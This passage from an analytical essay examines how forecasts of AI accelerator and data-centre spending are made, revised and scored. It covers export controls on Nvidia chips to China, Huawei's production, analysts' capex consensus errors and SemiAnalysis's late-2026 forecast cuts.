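Lee and Greenbaum list memory among the factors that do not materially change the total. They report that 25% more or less memory per chip has a modest effect, and they expect new factories to bring prices back to normal. Their method is unlikely to show a larger effect because it fixes compute spending before accounting for chip prices. In the rebuilt model, a 10% rise in accelerator prices lowers the total by $228 billion, because the same money buys fewer chips, which need fewer buildings.

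A model that fixed the number of chips would give the opposite result. If memory makes up 15% of an accelerator's cost, a doubling of its price would add $173 billion to the cost of the same chips if it lasted through 2026 and 2027, and $765 billion if it lasted all six years. Ignoring memory prices is therefore reasonable only if the 2026 rise is short-lived.

Lee and Greenbaum don't numerically test two of the four assumptions they call most important, construction delays and the mix of chip designs. In their baseline, neither changes the total much, because they assume that buyers respond to cheaper chips by using more computing and that delays postpone projects without cancelling them. Both could matter a great deal if those assumptions are wrong, but readers can't tell how much from the published figures.

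Lee and Greenbaum describe their work as a "scenario-based framework", not a forecast of future spending. This is a fair answer to the objection that the $7.6 trillion may be wrong, because a model can show which inputs matter even if its baseline is too low. It is a weaker defence of the claim that chip life matters most, because the framework is meant to rank assumptions.

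## Allowing for export controls and other policy changes

An export ban is a yes-or-no decision, unlike the cost of a data centre, which can fall anywhere within a range. A forecaster who averages the possible decisions into a single input can end up assuming a partial ban that nobody has proposed. The usual alternative is a tree that gives each possible decision its own branch, with a probability and a demand figure.

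### A tree with invented numbers

Suppose a chipmaker hopes to sell accelerators to a foreign country next year. Its own government may not license the sales, and even if it does, the buyers' government may block most of the imports. The chipmaker puts the chance of a licence at 60% and, if it gets one, the chance of import approval at 50%.

| Branch | Probability | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed, imports allowed | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 500,000 |
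| Licensed, imports mostly blocked | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 20,000 |
| Not licensed | 40% | 0 |

Average sales = 0.3 × 500,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 156,000

Sales are not close to 156,000 in any branch. A chipmaker that made that many would have at least 136,000 unsold in 70% of cases and would be 344,000 short in the other 30%.

The stocking rule that helps explain Anthropic's cautious buying works better here, and it doesn't use the average. If each missed sale costs $20,000 in profit and each unsold chip costs $10,000, the best quantity is at the 67th percentile (20 ÷ 30), or 20,000 chips. If the chipmaker can resell leftover chips elsewhere and loses only $5,000 on each, the best quantity rises to the 80th percentile, or 500,000 chips.

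Averages are still useful to an investor with shares in many companies, who can reasonably value each company on its average. A chipmaker that sells to 30 countries would probably sell about the sum of their averages if the countries' decisions were independent, but a single American rule can cover dozens of countries at once.

### Where the demand goes

The demand figure for each branch depends on what buyers do when they can't buy as planned. Suppose a country would have bought 100,000 foreign chips in each of two years, but in year 1 the exporting government announces a ban starting in year 2.

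| Buyers' response | Exporter's sales, year 1 | Exporter's sales, year 2 | Local chipmakers' sales, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do without | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent the same chips in data centres abroad | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Switch to local chips | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Stockpile before the ban | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

Direct exports to the country are zero in year 2 in every row, so that year's trade figures can't show which response occurred. Stockpiling is the most misleading response for anyone extending a trend, because sales double just before they fall to zero.

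During a shortage, the exporter sells other waiting customers the chips that the banned country would have bought, so its revenue may not fall at all.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, published general limits based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it connects to other chips. Nvidia warned that about $400 million of expected Chinese sales in one quarter were at risk, but later reported that other products sold in China had largely made up the loss. It also designed a version of the A100 with slower connections to stay within the limits, so the demand mostly moved to a different Nvidia chip.

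BIS closed that route in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and tightening the others. Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. It correctly forecast that their purchases would drop significantly in the next quarter and that growth elsewhere would more than compensate. China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage, while total data-centre revenue rose 27%. The forecast was easier than it looks because Nvidia had a queue of other customers at the time.

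### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, although approved companies could have exceeded the cap. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

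A forecaster who treated the published rule as settled in early 2025 would have cut expected sales to much of Asia and the Middle East, and then had to restore them four months later. Dropping that scenario altogether would also have been a mistake, because the same November 2026 rule introduces licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies operating there.

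### The H20 and its inventory charge

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it also needed a licence for this chip. Nvidia (2025) warned investors that charges for H20 stock and purchase commitments could reach about $5.5 billion.

Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion because the company reused some materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to the company statement quoted by TipRanks.

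Nvidia also forecast that the rule would cost it about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. That figure is much harder to check, because it depends on what sales would have been without the rule. H20 sales fell by $4 billion between the two quarters, but Chinese orders had been growing, so the loss could have been larger than the fall. Nellis reported for Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's cheap models. Some of those orders may have been stockpiling by companies that expected a ban, in which case $8 billion overstates the lasting loss.

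The analyst Richard Windsor thought Nvidia was unlikely to find other buyers for the H20. He estimated that the chip had only 14% of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end product, Mobile World Live reported. He was mostly right about the buyers. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the next quarter and about $650 million worth elsewhere, which let it reverse $180 million of its reserves. That was 4% of the original charge. A chip made for one restricted market has a very high surplus cost, so under the stocking rule Nvidia had good reason to make fewer than it expected to sell.

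By August 2025 the US government had agreed to license the H20 after all. Nvidia left China out of its $54 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter, but told analysts that it could sell another $2–5 billion of H20s there if political obstacles cleared. The obstacles remained, and H20 sales came to about $50 million. Total revenue was $57.0 billion, 6% above the forecast. Adding the middle of the H20 range would have brought the forecast closer to actual revenue, but only because overestimating sales to China would have offset underestimating sales elsewhere.

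### The H200, licensed in Washington and blocked in Beijing

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026, and the arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

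The Council on Foreign Relations considered a scenario in which the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. The Council, which was arguing against the exports, calculated that they would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. That calculation may well be correct, but the scenario also depended on Beijing's cooperation.

Beijing mostly withheld approval. In May, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" China to Huawei and, according to Forkast, told investors to expect nothing. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had US licences by July but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that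 each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but didn't explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would be 80,000 chips, less than 3% of the number in CFR's scenario. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. If each could buy 100,000 chips, a forecast based on licences would have predicted sales of up to a million.

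Nvidia assumed no such sales to China in its August 2026 forecast. Leaving out the $2.4 billion lowers the forecast's outcome ratio from 1.07 to 1.05, still outside Nvidia's 2% margin.

The number of H200s near China is unclear. Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission. They would be worth about $18 billion at the same assumed price, but Nvidia's reported sales to China over the two latest quarters were at most about $3.4 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stored chips or recorded their sale in another country, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

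### Forecasts of Chinese chip production

American controls also cover the tools and memory that China needs to make its own accelerators. A forecast of Chinese demand for Nvidia chips therefore depends partly on how many Ascend chips Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, can make.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
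| CFR, assumptions it considered very aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 estimates | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler gave Congress the Commerce Department's figure, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). If Epoch AI is right, Huawei made four times as many chips as that. Foreign parts may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign silicon and memory, and that a teardown of its leading 2025 chip found dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. A forecast of what Chinese factories could make would miss chips built with those parts. But Kessler used the figure to show how well the controls worked, and a figure used for that purpose should include them.

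SemiAnalysis forecast that factory capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei's chip production. It conservatively put the most advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of it went to Ascend dies, that would be enough for tens of millions a year. But Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the scarcest input. In its estimate for 2026, China's own HBM is enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, so extending the growth from 2025 to 2026 would probably overestimate Huawei's production in 2027.

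Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 chips. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

### What the Horinger site adds

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, checked Huawei's progress at a single site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which implied 286 megawatts of computing equipment across four buildings. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips filled the buildings, allowing four months for installation. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000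 older 910Bs.

The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028.

Horinger is weak evidence about total production, because Cottier and Bye used the sales estimates to choose the mix of chips. It does make the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends in 2025 look less likely. If Huawei could make only that many, Horinger alone would hold the equivalent of more than half a year's supply, and Cottier and Bye think Huawei's site at Wuhu is about as large or slightly larger. But at the low end of their estimate for Horinger, the site would have fewer than 50,000 910Cs, which Huawei could have supplied even if the Commerce Department's figure is right.

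### How much demand Chinese chips will meet

The research firm Bernstein has published some of the most detailed forecasts of the Chinese market. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, a report on Chinese AI chips, expected local products to rise from 17% of the market in 2023 to 55% in 2027. By then, it thought, the industry could have too few buyers instead of too few chips, and prices might fall. A later version, summarised by the website Aigazine, gives dollar figures:

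| | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand | $37 billion | $69 billion | $88 billion |
| Local production | $16 billion | $39 billion | $91 billion |

Local production would have to more than double in 2028 alone. That growth looks optimistic next to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output, if it used only Chinese HBM, could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because they use different units and buyers with no alternative may pay a lot for weak chips. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing and its supply is still widening.

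Bernstein's forecast for 2026 may have been too low. Bernstein expected Huawei to earn about $12 billion from accelerators, which works out to $8,000 per chip using Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that the best version sells for about $20,000. The other versions may be much cheaper, but probably not cheap enough to bring the average down to $8,000.

Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia was better. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that in early December 2025 Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to drop from 54% to 8% in 2026. Interpolating between Bernstein's demand figures gives a market of about $50 billion in 2026, and Nvidia's recent sales of $2.4–3.4 billion would be 5–7% of that. But Bernstein made the forecast days before Trump approved the H200, and Nvidia's share could have been several times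 larger if Beijing had welcomed the chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

All these figures leave out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An October 2026 forecast put it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year. A forecaster who measured Chinese demand by the chips inside China would therefore miss a large part of it.

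Three weeks later, BIS (2026) introduced a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold given by Morrison Foerster is equivalent to about 760 H100s across a single site or a group of linked sites. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The forecast of 2.8 million assumed that rental would remain legal, so a much lower figure in 2027 would not show that the estimate of demand was wrong.

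The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, or 10–14% of Nvidia's current annual rate, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress replied that Nvidia's revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for its newer chips. Kress has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's experience after the 2023 rule supports the argument. Jefferies could be right about the lost demand and still be wrong about revenue if the shortage lasts through 2027. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter again assumes no revenue from Chinese data-centre computing, a much safer assumption this time because Nvidia itself has ended the shipments.

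Sales records are a poor guide to how much of Nvidia's business depends on China. Technopolis News reports that critics trace as much as 20% of its revenue to Chinese demand. Nvidia has said that many customers send their invoices through Singapore but have the chips delivered elsewhere, so the $104 billion in revenue that the outlet reports for its Singapore subsidiary in 2025 is weak evidence of Chinese demand. Chinese AI models are better evidence, because all the leading ones show signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. An export lawyer told the outlet that this training may have happened in data centres outside China. Renting the chips there could have been legal, whereas smuggling them into China would not have been, and the finished model looks the same either way. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government can't know how China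 uses this computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

Smuggling and overseas rentals can also hide errors in a forecast. Suppose an analyst predicts that a ban will cut Chinese purchases by 300,000 chips, and recorded exports to China fall by exactly that many. If smugglers bring in 100,000 through Malaysia and Chinese companies rent another 120,000 there, the ban has removed only 80,000 chips' worth of demand. The forecast for China appears perfect, but the one for Malaysia is 220,000 too low. An analyst who learns of the smuggling and adds 100,000 chips to Nvidia's worldwide sales would count them twice, because Nvidia already recorded them as sales to Malaysia.

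## What repeated revisions reveal

Many forecasters update their figures several times before the target year, so anyone can already check how their forecasts for 2028 have changed between editions. Comparing those forecasts with actual sales has to wait until 2028 is over, and even then smuggled or rented chips may make the comparison less accurate.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

If an analyst forecasts that a company will spend $100 billion next year but expects to raise that forecast to $110 billion next month, the analyst should publish $110 billion today. A forecaster who uses all the available information changes a forecast only after a surprise, and surprises should average to zero.

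In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test, which fits a line through pairs of successive revisions:

Latest revision = a + b × previous revision + surprise

If forecasters use their information fully, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, which suggests that forecasters adjust too slowly. If b is negative, forecasters overreact and then backtrack. The test doesn't use outcomes, so it works even on forecasts for 2030.

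The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published a related regression in 2015 that does use outcomes:

Actual figure − forecast = α + β × latest revision + surprise

If β is zero, the latest revision does not help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model, they take in a share 1 ÷ (1 + β) of the news at each revision. For professional forecasts of US inflation, β was about 1.2, so forecasters took in slightly less than half of the news each quarter.

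In this invented example, the consensus estimate for a year's spending is $500 billion when news arrives that justifies $600 billion. Analysts close half of the remaining gap in each new edition of the forecast.

| Edition | Forecast, $ billion | Revision | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 550 | +50 | 50 |
| 3 | 575 | +25 | 25 |
| 4 | 587.5 | +12.5 | 12.5 |

Each revision is half the previous one, so b is 0.5. The remaining error always equals the latest revision, so β is 1 and analysts take in half of the news each time. A reader who knew this could improve on the second edition's forecast by adding its revision again, which gives 550 + 50 = 600.

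A run of increases doesn't prove that forecasters are slow, however. Suppose that each quarter a boom has a 90% chance of continuing, which justifies adding $10 billion to the forecast, and a 10% chance of ending, which justifies subtracting $90 billion. The average revision is zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90), so a forecaster who makes these changes is using all the information, yet the chance of four increases in a row is 66%. Almost all the data on AI hardware come from a single boom, including the WSTS forecasts for 2026, which rose in every edition.

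### Low estimates three years in a row

Stock analysts' estimates of hyperscalers' capital spending have been too low for several years. According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), consensus estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

Yearly totals in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the investment company Vanguard, make it possible to estimate the size of the forecast errors. The last column below shows how a naive benchmark would have done. This benchmark assumes that the previous year's growth repeats, and a useful forecast should beat it.

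| Year | Growth implied at the start of the year | Actual growth | Outcome ratio, consensus | Outcome ratio, naive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | 56% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | About 20% | 73% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | About 30% | About 90% (August consensus) | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The naive benchmark is more accurate than the analysts' forecasts for 2025 and 2026 but much less accurate for 2024, because spending had fallen by 3% in 2023 and analysts correctly expected the fall not to continue. The ratios are approximate because neither Goldman Sachs nor Vanguard lists the companies behind these totals.

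The consensus for 2026 rose throughout the year before August:

| Date | Consensus for 2026, $ billion | Provisional outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 465 | 1.71 |
| December 2025 | 527 | 1.51 |
| January 2026 | 540 | 1.47 |
| February 2026 | 667 | 1.19 |
| August 2026 | 794 | – |

The January figure comes from Cingari's *AI Overdrive* (2026), which reports that the February consensus was $127 billion higher than at the start of the earnings season. The August figure, which serves as the provisional outcome, comes from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

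These figures are comparable only if they cover the same companies. For August, Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) lists Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It puts their spending at $330 billion for the first half of 2026 and an estimated $469 billion for the second. The total, $799 billion, is within 1% of Goldman Sachs's figure, so both probably cover the same five companies. The February consensus implied 62% growth, which puts 2025 spending at $412 billion. That is close to Vanguard's figure of $416 billion for 2025, which it pairs with $777 billion for 2026, so the group probably didn't change much between February and August.

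Spending totals can differ between sources even for a quarter that has ended. Goldman Sachs put hyperscalers' spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts only four companies, excluding Oracle, but gives a growth rate that implies about $114 billion for the same quarter. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, which let a company pay for equipment over time, and this probably explains the higher figure.

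After rising $127 billion in January and February, the consensus still had to rise another $127 billion. That happens to match the invented example, in which β is 1, but one target year is far too little data for a regression.

Analysts' responses to their earlier errors are better evidence of slow adjustment. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs publicly pointed out that the consensus had been much too low for two years, yet in January the consensus still implied growth of only about 30%. Goldman Sachs also corrected too little. Based on the scale of earlier investment booms, it estimated that the total could exceed the December consensus by up to $200 billion and reach $727 billion. In February its upside case was $700–725 billion. Both estimates were well below the August consensus.

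Analysts also kept expecting growth to slow. In December 2025 they forecast that year-on-year growth would fall to 25% by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald's four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

Estimates for 2027 have risen even faster. Dow Jones reports that analysts have raised their fiscal 2027 estimates for the five companies by an average of 183%, compared with an average revision of 33% in the past decade. Alphabet's estimate went from $82 billion to $301 billion. In September, 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected the five to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, against a consensus of $1.1 trillion. Vanguard's consensus figures then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts have forecast an end to growth too early before, though they may be right this time.

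### Why analysts may adjust slowly

Analysts rely heavily on company guidance. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled at least $640 billion early in the year and $720–745 billion in July. That increase, about $90 billion at the midpoints, could account for most of the $127 billion rise in the consensus between February and August.

Companies have a reason to reveal large spending plans gradually. In July, Alphabet raised its maximum planned spending for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion, and its shares fell 7% the next day. In October, executives said that spending in 2027 would "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more", without giving totals. An analyst who waits for a total before raising an estimate ignores this information, so the later upward revision will be predictable.

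Guidance can also fall for reasons other than weaker demand. In October, Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

Herding is another possible explanation, since analysts have an excuse for being wrong when everyone else was wrong too. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced analysts whose earnings forecasts strayed from the consensus were more likely to lose their jobs, even after allowing for accuracy. Similar pressure may affect estimates of capital spending.

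But a consensus can be slow to change without herding. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model, each forecaster sees only part of the news and can't be sure how reliable it is, so each sensibly makes only part of the full revision. The average then changes too slowly even though nobody is copying anyone or making a mistake. Researchers would need the individual estimates to tell the two explanations apart, because the average looks the same in both cases.

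Analysts may also have less to lose from forecasting too low than too high. If an analyst predicts 20% growth and spending grows by 60%, clients who own chip shares have probably still made money, but they may have lost a lot if the analyst predicts 60% and spending grows by only 20%. If an overestimate hurts the analyst twice as much as an underestimate of the same size, the logic of the stocking rule implies that the best number to publish is the 33rd percentile of the outcomes the analyst thinks are possible.

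Such an analyst would raise the estimate over time even without any news, because the 33rd percentile gets closer to the middle as uncertainty shrinks. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 billion, the published estimate starts $43 billion below the middle. Once the standard deviation falls to $20 billion, the gap is $9 billion, so the estimate has risen by $34 billion. The 2026 consensus rose far more, by $254 billion between January and August, so caution alone probably can't explain the errors unless analysts were far less certain than this.

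Some of the increases must also have reflected real surprises, since few people in January expected companies to find so much use for AI agents. Still, the consensus started too low three times in a row, which suggests that a reader should have adjusted it upwards. The same applies to forecasts built on analysts' estimates, such as the $7.6 trillion baseline that Goldman Sachs scaled up from expected Nvidia revenue. But a reader who always adjusts upwards risks making the largest error when the boom ends.

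### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

On 13 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis sharply lowered the forecasts of world spending on accelerators that it had issued 11 days earlier. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* estimates how many chips suppliers could make from their wafer, packaging and memory orders, estimates shipments separately, and then reconciles the two. SemiAnalysis sends its update notes to the model's subscribers, so public accounts of the cut come from others. The fullest is *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, from the newsletter 456X Semi-AI (2026).

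| Year | Previous forecast, $ billion | New forecast, $ billion | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 392 | 392 | Almost none |
| 2027 | About 770 | 627 | 19% |
| 2028 | About 1,050 | 758 | 28% |
| 2029 | About 1,350 | 796 | 41% |
| 2030 | 1,531 | 923 | 40% |

The previous figures for 2027 to 2029 are calculated from the new ones and the size of the cuts. For 2028, 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* gives a previous figure of $1.04 trillion, which would make the cut 27%. Spending still grows every year in the new forecast, but by only 5% in 2029.

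SemiAnalysis gave three reasons, according to 456X Semi-AI. New revenue at the leading AI companies grew more slowly in the third quarter. Lenders and investors became more cautious, especially about data centres that no hyperscaler had agreed to use. After the US midterm elections on 3 November, the firm also expected delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It considered the first two reasons more important.

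The firm's articles from the preceding weeks had a different emphasis. On 19 October, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, defended their "aggressive 2027-28 forecast", citing nearly $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed that year. They expected the extra capacity to speed up AI companies' revenue growth. On 1 November, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, described 2027 as largely locked in, with three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states already under construction. They were less sure of 2028, when the United States was due to add 62.2 gigawatts, most of which was not yet under construction. They called a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to the forecast.

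Twelve days later, SemiAnalysis ranked revenue and financing above political delays. The 5.8 gigawatts are less than a tenth of the American capacity planned for 2028, which supports that ranking. But the third quarter had ended a month before the previous edition, and investors' caution presumably didn't begin in those 11 days. Either the firm received important figures on revenue and financing in that time, or the previous edition was already out of date. The second would be the kind of slow adjustment that Nordhaus's test is meant to detect, although the articles and the accelerator model cover different things and the firm may update them on different schedules.

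### Price and volume

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2030 spending by 40%, and most of that cut comes from lower prices. It reduced its forecast of total accelerator silicon area by 15% and of HBM capacity by 12%. Forecast spending per unit of silicon area is therefore 29% lower than in the previous edition (0.60 ÷ 0.85 = 0.71). Using logarithms so that the two effects add up, price accounts for about two-thirds of the cut and volume for a third.

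The forecasts for 2028 fell by 30% for HBM capacity and 28% for spending, so by this measure lower volume explains the whole cut in spending. 456X Semi-AI writes that falling prices largely drove the cuts, which is true of 2030 but doesn't seem to be true of 2028. HBM capacity is an imperfect measure of volume, though, because designers can put less memory on each chip.

SemiAnalysis expects memory to become cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. The effect of memory prices is clearest for Broadcom. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Broadcom's 2026–2030 custom-chip revenue by 11% but did not change the number of chips it expects.

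Nvidia has much more to lose than TSMC. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027, rising to 66% for 2030, partly because Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies that may struggle to borrow. TSMC is less exposed because it charges for wafers. In the new forecast, the area of silicon grows by 80% in 2028 while spending grows by 21%. Spending per unit of silicon therefore falls by about a third, but a chip manufacturer could still have an excellent year.

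Utilities would face yet another kind of error. The firm cut its forecast of accelerators' power demand by about a third, but 60% of the reduction for 2030 comes from lower assumptions about how much power future chips will draw.

### What other forecasters said

The day before the cut, Bernstein cited a consensus forecast of about $1.6 trillion in capital spending for 2028 and, according to 456X Semi-AI, had not yet seen a change in chip demand. But Bernstein's accelerator forecasts dated from before the election. A week after the cut, *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs expected AI spending to grow fastest in 2027 and keep rising after that. The new SemiAnalysis forecast also shows growth slowing, from 60% in 2027 to 21% in 2028.

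In July, AMD forecast $1.4 trillion for 2030 and Creative Strategies forecast $1.36 trillion. Both forecasts were slightly below SemiAnalysis's old figure and are now about 50% above its new one. They don't independently confirm the old figure, because both predate the third-quarter slowdown.

SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast even though it was still more optimistic than the consensus about AI companies' revenue. It made the cut because it thought lenders would act on the consensus. Its forecast of chip sales therefore depends partly on other people's forecasts.

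### A revision is not an outcome

SemiAnalysis's new figure for 2028 is 0.72 times its old one. This ratio compares two forecasts, so it isn't an outcome ratio, and the old forecast could still turn out to be closer to the actual figure.

On 9 December, 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026) reported that the firm had cut its 2028 forecast again, from $758 billion to $590 billion, excluding China. Treating the revised forecast as the outcome would lower the ratio for the early November edition from 0.72 to 0.56, although 2028 has not begun. The forecast for 2027 apparently rose from $627 billion to $726 billion, unless the firm changed what it counts.

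This time forecast volume fell at least as much as forecast spending. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of new AI capacity in 2028 by 25%, from 50.5 to 38 gigawatts. OpenAI accounted for 6 gigawatts of the reduction and Meta for 2, while the forecast for Anthropic did not change. The firm estimated that the annualised revenue added by AI companies had fallen from $35 billion in the second quarter to $33 billion in the third, and could fall to $20–25 billion in the fourth. Because the third-quarter fall was only 6%, much of the case for weaker demand depends on the estimate for the fourth quarter, which isn't over.

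Two cuts within four weeks fit the pattern of slow adjustment, but two revisions are very little evidence, and the weaker fourth quarter may be new information. SemiAnalysis also warned that it might lower its figures for 2029 and 2030 if revenue growth doesn't pick up. It should lower those forecasts now if it thinks cuts are more likely than increases of the same size, but it is right to wait if it thinks a recovery is just as likely.

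The cuts could also affect the outcome. If lenders respond by turning down data-centre projects, chip sales in 2028 will be lower than they would otherwise have been, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

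## Why outcomes are hard to measure and forecasts hard to score

Even after a target year ends, nobody knows how many accelerators buyers wanted. Companies report what they sold, and sales are the smaller of two numbers:

Sales = min(demand, supply)

Suppose buyers want 1.5 million accelerators in a year but factories can make only 1 million, leaving demand for 500,000 unmet. If the outcome ratio is sales divided by forecast demand, an analyst who correctly predicted demand of 1.5 million gets 0.67, which looks like a serious overestimate. An analyst who predicted 1 million gets a perfect 1 despite underestimating demand by a third.

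Sales in a shortage set only a lower limit on demand. Buyers took at least 1 million units, so a forecast of 600,000 was too low, but we can't tell from sales whether a forecast of 2 million was too high. This makes it much easier to identify forecasters who were too cautious during the boom than those who were too optimistic.

### Signs of unmet demand

Rising rental prices are one sign of a shortage, because companies that rent out accelerators by the hour can charge more when renters compete for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%. The chip had been on sale for more than three years by then, so its rent would normally have been falling.

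The size of the chip shortage is harder to estimate. The formula that links memory prices to shortages applies here too, but the result depends on the price elasticity, which nobody knows. A 28% rise in rents implies that demand at the old price exceeded supply by 28% if the elasticity is 1, but by only 8% if it is 0.3.

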